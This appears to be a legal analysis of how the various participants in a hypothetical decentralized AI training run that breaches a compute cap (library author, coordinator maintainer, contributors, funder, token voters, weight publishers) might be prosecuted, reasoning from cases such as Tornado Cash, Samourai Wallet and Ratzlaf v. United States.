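Arrests after a run has finished cannot bring back the model, but the fear of arrest could stop a run from finishing, because its members have to keep their machines on for months. How much each member has to fear depends on what that member does. The software cases are the best guide available, and the people in them went very different distances:

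| Person and software | How far they went | Power to stop it | Knowledge | Profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann, PGP | Wrote it, and friends posted it | None once others had copies | Knew that exporting it might be illegal | None from the release | No charges |
| Mendelsohn and Bentsen, SOAP | Sold it and helped buyers use it | Could stop selling and helping | Knew most buyers were illegal bookmakers | Sales | Convicted, three years' probation |
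| Bernstein and Junger, encryption code | Wanted to publish it | Not at issue | Not at issue | Not at issue | Civil suits, one of which produced a binding ruling that source code is speech |
| Corley, DeCSS | Published it and linked to copies | Over his own website only | Knew what it did | Not at issue | Civil order to stop |
| Pertsev, Tornado Cash | All six steps, from writing to profiting | Over the website, but not the main pools after May 2020 | Knew stolen money was arriving | Just under €2 million, on the court's finding | Convicted, 64 months, appeal pending |
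| Storm, Tornado Cash | All six steps | The same as Pertsev | Knew stolen money was arriving | A share of more than $12 million, on the government's figure | Convicted on one count of three, motion for acquittal pending |
| Rodriguez and Hill, Samourai Wallet | All six steps | Could switch off the server | Admitted knowing | About $6.4 million in fees | Pleaded guilty, five and four years |
| Sterlingov, Bitcoin Fog | Ran the service, on the jury's finding | Could switch off the service | Knew, on the jury's finding | Fees on withdrawals | Convicted, twelve and a half years, upheld on appeal |

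Every convicted defendant had done more than publish software. They had sold it or run a service with it, they knew that criminals were among the users, and they earned money. Because these facts always occurred together, the cases can't show whether any one of them would have been enough. No court has tried any of these people for publishing alone, so the pattern partly reflects whom prosecutors chose to charge and doesn't prove that publishing alone is safe. Not all of the convicted defendants could stop the system, since Pertsev and Storm had no control over the main pools.

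Conditional intent was enough to convict Pertsev under Dutch law, but it would not have been enough to convict Storm under American law. Someone who suspects that a training run is too big and continues anyway could therefore be an intentional offender in the Netherlands, while an American prosecutor would still have to prove that they knew it was too big.

### An invented law and an invented run

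No court has ruled on anything like the following example. Its predictions are based on an analogy to the defendants in the table, and they are less reliable the more the people in the example differ from those defendants.

Suppose several countries, including the United States and the Netherlands, make it a crime to knowingly carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, alone or with others. Under the Dutch law, conditional intent is enough. None of these laws mentions model weights. A group of 300 contributors in several countries then completes a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each supplies 10^22 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the cap.

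That share is modest. One H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, could supply it in about 116 days of uninterrupted work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer would need between one and three years. If all 300 machines ran steadily at the H100's speed, the run would pass the cap on about the 39th day.

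If 199 of the 300 contributors dropped out, the other 101 would still exceed the cap. A prosecutor therefore can't argue that any one contributor was necessary for the breach, and has to rely on what the contributors did together.

### The library author and the coordinator's maintainer

The group uses a general open-source training library, as thousands of students and companies do. The best charge against the library's author would be aiding and abetting the run, but it is weak. Prosecutors would have to show that he wanted the run to succeed and acted to help it, but he only gave the group the same library he gave everyone else. The wholesalers in *Falcone*, whose sugar and yeast ended up in illegal stills, went free on similar facts.

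*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on criminal liability for AI, offers a more recent parallel. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs, alleging that it had carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies even after repeated official warnings. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers. The department dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had expressed doubt that it could prove FedEx intended the drugs to reach people illegally.

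The author would be in more danger if he helped the group directly. Suppose its members report a fault that appears only in runs larger than the cap, and he fixes it after reading what they are doing. No lawful user needs that fix, so his position would be similar to that of Mendelsohn and Bentsen, who gave a bookmaker a demonstration and offered support by telephone.

The library developer's position is a little less certain under Dutch law. If a court asked what portion of the library's use was illegal, as the judges did with the Ether in Tornado Cash, it would find almost none. But if it asked whether there was a considerable chance that someone would eventually use a popular library for a banned run, it might find that there was. Pertsev's judges did not have to choose between these questions, because nearly 30 per cent of the money was criminal. The first question is surely better, since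 the second would put the developer of almost any widely used program at legal risk.

The member who maintains the coordinator, the program that assigns work to the 300 machines and merges their results, is probably the easiest to convict. Prosecutors could charge her with carrying out the run, because the machines couldn't work together without her program. They could also charge her with conspiracy. She could hardly claim not to know the total amount of work, since a program that assigns the work has to keep count of it.

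The maintainer's best defence depends on the design. If the contributors' computers merge the results among themselves, and she only releases updates that they may or may not install, she can say that she wrote software and other people ran it. Storm's lawyers made the same argument about the pools. He was convicted anyway, but Judge Failla has yet to rule on whether the evidence supports the conviction. If the maintainer runs a central server, she could have stopped at any time, which was also the problem for Samourai's founders.

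A maintainer's efforts to hide the run could be the strongest evidence against her. Kryś and colleagues note that organisers could deliberately synchronise the machines less often so that their traffic would not show a recognisable pattern. Just Security describes how prosecutors used comparable evidence against Backpage, a classified advertising website. Its staff rewrote prostitution advertisements to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. Backpage's help was detailed and useful only to people advertising something illegal. Disguising a training run's traffic mostly helps people whose run is illegal, although a maintainer might claim that she was saving bandwidth.

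### A contributor who knows the total

One contributor reads the project's public plan, sees that it aims for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, knows about the cap, and connects her H100. The best charge against her is jointly carrying out the training run, and conspiracy would be a good second charge. She has never met the other 299 contributors, but an agreement can be unspoken, and joining a project whose sign-up page gives the size of the run is strong evidence of one.

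One of 300 participants in an illegal run would argue that her own machine did only 1 per cent of the computation the law allows. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it for all 300 would mean that nobody was guilty of a run that plainly broke the law. But much depends on the statute's wording. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*, the training clause of the MIRI draft, would have governments forbid anyone in their territory "to conduct training runs above these thresholds". It is unclear whether someone who performs one three-hundredth of a run is conducting it. Legislators could avoid this problem by making it an offence to take part in such a run.

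Leaving early would help her only partly. If she disconnected on the 30th day, the run would still be below the cap and nobody would have completed the offence. But American prosecutors could charge her with conspiracy, since she had made the agreement and taken a step towards carrying it out.

### The law on splitting cash deposits

American law already punishes people for combining small acts that would each be legal. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and launderers used to avoid the reports by making several smaller deposits. Congress made this a crime, called structuring, in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from splitting up a transaction, or helping to split one up, in order to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the offender was also breaking another law or took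 part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The Treasury's definition of structuring (in the eCFR, the online federal regulations) suits a group particularly well. A person can structure alone or with others, in any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, and no bank has to receive more than $10,000 on any day. If "bank" became "computer" and "$10,000" became "10^24 FLOP", the definition would describe the 300 contributors quite closely.

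In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much such a person must know. Waldemar Ratzlaf had lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, an official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, and later admitted that he did so to avoid the reports. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove he knew this was illegal, and the jury convicted him.

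The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause applied to people "willfully violating" the rule, and Justice Ginsburg held that "willfully" had to mean more than the purpose of evasion that the rule already required. The government argued that nobody splits deposits innocently. Ginsburg responded with the example of a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because she thinks reports to the tax authorities might lead to an audit. Other people might fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

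According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, many pending cases failed after the ruling because agents had not collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. Courts also applied the ruling to old cases, and people with final convictions petitioned to overturn them. In September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the offence. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report.

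A legislature could copy the amended law and forbid anyone to contribute any amount of computing to a training run for the purpose of evading the cap. That would defeat the 1 per cent argument, but many of the contributors would lack the required purpose. Ratzlaf had the whole sum of money and split it up, whereas most of the 300 never had enough computing power for the whole run and divided the work because none of them could afford to do it alone. Some joined for tokens or out of curiosity, and would have done so without a cap.

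The model fits a single wealthy organisation much better. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Ratzlaf did almost exactly this with the banks. The model could also fit the organisers of the 300. The MIRI draft would require developers to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. If the organisers had set every share just below 10^22, jurors might draw the same conclusion as they would from a long series of $9,900 deposits.

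*Ratzlaf* also shows that liability can depend on whether a statute says "wilfully" or "knowingly". A contributor may know the size of the run but not that there is a cap. She has a defence if the law punishes only wilful violations, but probably has none if it punishes anyone who knowingly takes part in a run of that size, because ignorance of the law is ordinarily no excuse.

### A contributor who does not know

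Another contributor installs an app that pays him in tokens while his gaming computer is idle. He knows that it trains AI models but has never asked how large they are. Prosecutors would have to bring the same charge as against the informed contributor and argue that he was wilfully blind, meaning that he deliberately avoided learning the facts. That argument might succeed against an engineer who told a friend not to tell him the total, but it would be hopeless against someone who never thought about it. *Falcone* would also help such a person, for the same reason that it helps the library author.

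In the Netherlands, prosecutors would have to show that an app user recognised and accepted a considerable chance that the training run was illegal. The closest case is that of a man who gave someone else his bank card and was acquitted on appeal. The evidence against him was stronger than it would be against most app users, because handing over a bank card is obviously risky and running a popular app is not.

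Legislators could make this a strict liability offence, so that a defendant's ignorance wouldn't matter. But with long sentences at stake, American judges might well interpret the law as requiring knowledge anyway.

A simpler approach would be to tell participants about the legal limit. In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to inform customers that structuring was illegal, but it withdrew the plan the next year, according to a footnote in *Ratzlaf*. A training law could require coordinating software to display the planned size of a run and the legal limit before anyone joined. Lawbreakers would leave this out of their software, but an agency could post the same notice in the project's chat channel. Anyone who saw the notice and kept a machine running would struggle to plead ignorance. Many participants would presumably leave the project, which may matter more to the agency than convicting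 them.

### The funder and the token voter

A wealthy supporter might pay for the engineers and the tokens that reward contributors. The best charge against him is conspiracy if he knew the plan and aiding and abetting if he merely backed it. Unlike the wholesalers in *Falcone*, he isn't selling anything, so he cannot say the group was just another customer. But he can say he paid for research in general and let others choose the training run.

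How a funder paid could decide whether he is convicted. An unrestricted grant to a laboratory that also trains small models would support a claim that he did not mean to fund the illegal run. Payments that fall due as the run passes 10^24 and then 2 × 10^24 FLOP would defeat that claim, since he would have been paying for the illegal part. *Direct Sales*, in which a drug company's continuing shipments and encouragement showed that it wanted its customer's illegal business to succeed, would then count against him. None of the people convicted over the mixers was only an investor, so there is little to indicate how prosecutors would treat one. The MIRI draft would go further than ordinary conspiracy law by having governments forbid people to pay for banned research.

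Someone who holds the project's voting tokens may be much less involved in it. If she only holds a token while its price rises during an illegal run, she profits without doing anything, which isn't a crime in the example. Voting does count as conduct, and if a proposal read "train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP", a vote in favour would be close to a written agreement to join the conspiracy. The blockchain would also publicly record when she cast it. Her best defence is that her vote did not affect the result, but conspiracy depends only on whether she agreed.

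The Tornado Cash cases show that the share of votes can matter. The Dutch judges pointed to the 30 per cent of voting rights that the founders and a couple of investors held together, and OFAC said it had not sanctioned the members of the DAO. Prosecutors of a training group would probably also pursue the few people whose votes carried the proposal. Ordinary holders would have more reason to worry that their votes could be used as evidence, since a holder who voted in favour and also supplied a GPU could not claim to be an uninformed contributor.

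### Publishing and downloading the weights

Under the hypothetical law, the crime is the training run, which ends before anyone can publish the finished weights. If a member of the group agreed at the outset to release them, prosecutors could charge him with conspiracy to carry out the run and use the release as evidence of his part in the plan. A stranger who later obtained the weights and published them would be much harder to prosecute, because he took no part in the training and a person cannot normally aid a crime that has already ended.

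To punish the stranger, a legislature would have to make publication itself an offence, as New Jersey did with gun files. His best defence would then be the First Amendment. The ruling against Corley would be the main obstacle, but he might be able to distinguish his case on its facts. Training DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about as much computation as the hypothetical run. If such models are already widely available, the government would struggle to show that one more does real harm, which Judge Martin's test in Junger's case would require. Harm would be easier to show for a model more dangerous than any already available.

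Publishers might also worry about being prosecuted for what strangers do with a model. Under the *Smith & Wesson* decision, a publisher would be guilty of aiding a user's crime only if he wanted it to succeed. A charge based on recklessness would avoid that requirement, and Just Security discusses two attempts to bring one. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The state argued that Ford's executives had known about the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. In California, Marjorie Knoller ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents involving her two large dogs before they killed a neighbour. Ruling on her murder conviction, the state's Supreme Court held that the charge required awareness of endangering someone's life.

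A publisher who released weights after his own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon would look more like Knoller than like Ford. But the deaths in those cases followed directly from a dangerous animal or a defective car. A death caused with a published model would probably involve another person who chose to kill, and courts are reluctant to hold someone responsible for an earlier act that made such a killing possible.

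The later downloader faces the least legal risk of the eight. She had no part in the run, and nothing she did is a crime under the invented law. Americans who had a copy of PGP were in a similar position, since possessing it was legal throughout the investigation. Her position would change if she trained the model further on a large scale, for which the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Legislators could also forbid possession, but enforcing the ban would mean finding people who had copied a file in private. Kryś and colleagues point out that serving a large model to many users still takes specialised hardware, most of it in data centres, where governments could more easily act.

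### How a training ban would differ from the laws used against mixers

Prosecutors in the mixer cases had to apply laws about money to new software. Storm's defence is largely that he transmitted nothing, because users moved their own funds. A cap on training would name the forbidden act, so nobody would need to argue about whether training a model counts as something else. Storm also relies on the Supreme Court's rulings for Twitter, the gun makers and Cox, but those concerned companies whose products or services other people had used to do wrong. The rulings would not help contributors, whose own machines perform part of the banned run, though they would still protect the author of a general library, and perhaps the funder.

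A defense based on lawful use would also be weaker for a training group. Most of the money in Tornado Cash had no known link to crime, and its defenders could describe the thieves as a minority who abused a neutral tool. The hypothetical training run is entirely unlawful once it passes the cap, whatever its members hope to do with the model.

A finished smart contract keeps working without anyone maintaining it, but a training run needs electricity, hardware and repairs every day. Nobody in the group could therefore claim, as Pertsev did about the pools, that the run was beyond their control. However, a contributor can end her responsibility by disconnecting, because from then on she supplies nothing. The Dutch judgment left it unclear how a founder could end his responsibility for pools he could no longer alter.

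Both differences make it easier to convict the members of a training group than the makers of a mixer, but convictions would do less good. Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev within three months of opening their inquiry, so the police could plausibly interrupt a run that takes four months. A trial takes far longer; Storm's began almost two years after his arrest. If the group had released its weights in the meantime, a guilty verdict would punish its members but leave the model in use. Convictions over PGP or the gun files would also have left copies in use, but each copy did its harm, if any, separately. MIRI fears a model so capable that a single release, or even the training itself, could be a catastrophe.

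Someone who shares that fear should not rely on prosecutions, because they work only if people survive to hold trials. MIRI's draft therefore focuses mostly on controlling chips. Prosecutors could still help a little by acting early. A conspiracy charge does not require the run to have crossed the cap, so police could arrest the organisers in the first few weeks. But the run would still be of legal size, so prosecutors would have to rely on a stated plan, and an organiser could claim that he had meant to stop at 10^24 FLOP.

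### Participants in countries without the ban

Some of the 300 might live in countries that never adopted the cap. If 200 of them do, the machines in the countries with the cap perform exactly 10^24 FLOP, which does not exceed the limit. A law that counted only domestic computing would therefore permit the run, and organisers could arrange this in advance. The MIRI draft refers to any training run above the threshold, which suggests that governments are meant to count the whole run wherever the machines are.

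Contributors in countries with the ban would have no good defence if the law counted the whole training run. Contributors elsewhere would have broken no law at home. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so they would be fairly safe if they stayed there, but they would risk arrest if they travelled. American agents arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport, and Portuguese police arrested Hill at the request of the United States. Semenov was still at large two years after his indictment.

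A prosecutor would also need a link between the foreigner and the country bringing the charge. Law360 reports that the appeals court in the Bitcoin Fog case found an adequate connection with Washington, where an undercover agent had used the service. An agent in Washington who joined the training run with a single GPU would receive work from the coordinator and send back results. That connection might be enough to try a foreign maintainer there, but it would be much weaker against an ordinary contributor abroad, whose computer may never have exchanged data with the agent's.

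The MIRI draft deals with outsiders mainly through governments. Members would not have to enforce the ban on countries that had not signed, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so, wording that MIRI says it modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that the duty not to assist banned research would apply to people and companies from member countries wherever they went, and that researchers would have to know they risked arrest for such work even if they moved to a country outside the agreement. An American who moved to such a country to join the invented run could thus face charges when he came home, if Congress wrote the law to apply abroad, while a local citizen who took part would not have broken any law that applied to him.

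The team would address that gap mainly by denying countries outside the agreement access to advanced chips and the machines for making them. This would probably constrain a project that needs H100s. It would do less to stop contributors who already own gaming computers, although each of them would need years to supply one share. The remaining measures range from sanctions to cyber-attacks and, in extreme cases, the destruction of equipment. It is hard to imagine countries using these against 200 people's home computers in a dozen countries.

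### Would such charges deter lawful research?

Civil-liberties groups would object that these charges reach well beyond the people who break the cap. A university team with little money might link computers in several cities for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, which would be legal under the hypothetical law but would look from outside like the early weeks of an illegal run. The team could not be sure investigators would believe them, and an investigation can ruin people even if it never leads to charges. The company behind the Phoenix wallet withdrew it from American app stores within days of the Samourai arrests, although nobody had accused the company of anything. Volunteers with no legal department would probably be even more cautious.

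The chilling effect would be strongest for people who write general tools. If they thought that answering a stranger's technical question could make them accomplices, some would stop answering, and much open-source software depends on such help.

Defenders of a cap can reply that two limits would protect nearly all of this work. The first is the size limit, which gives people a number they can check before they start. The mixer developers had no such number. The second is a requirement of knowledge or purpose, which would protect the library author, the uninformed contributor and anyone who made an honest mistake in the arithmetic. Legislators could add the stricter test from *Ratzlaf* for everyone except the organisers, so that a helper would be guilty only if he knew the run was illegal. That would make some guilty helpers harder to convict, which seems acceptable because the people worth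 stopping are mostly the ones who run the project.

The reply is convincing for a fixed cap that covers only training, but the MIRI draft covers more than training and allows its FLOP thresholds to change. Its technical body could change them immediately if it thought waiting would endanger security. The change would last 30 days unless the agreement's council objected. A legal project could therefore become illegal halfway through, and its contributors would need notice and time to disconnect before anyone could fairly prosecute them.

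The size limit and the knowledge requirement would not protect a researcher whose work on decentralized training methods was banned under the draft. Her offence would be publishing the paper, even if she had trained nothing larger than a toy model, and she would know what she was publishing. Her best precedents would be the court rulings that protected source code because people use it to exchange ideas.
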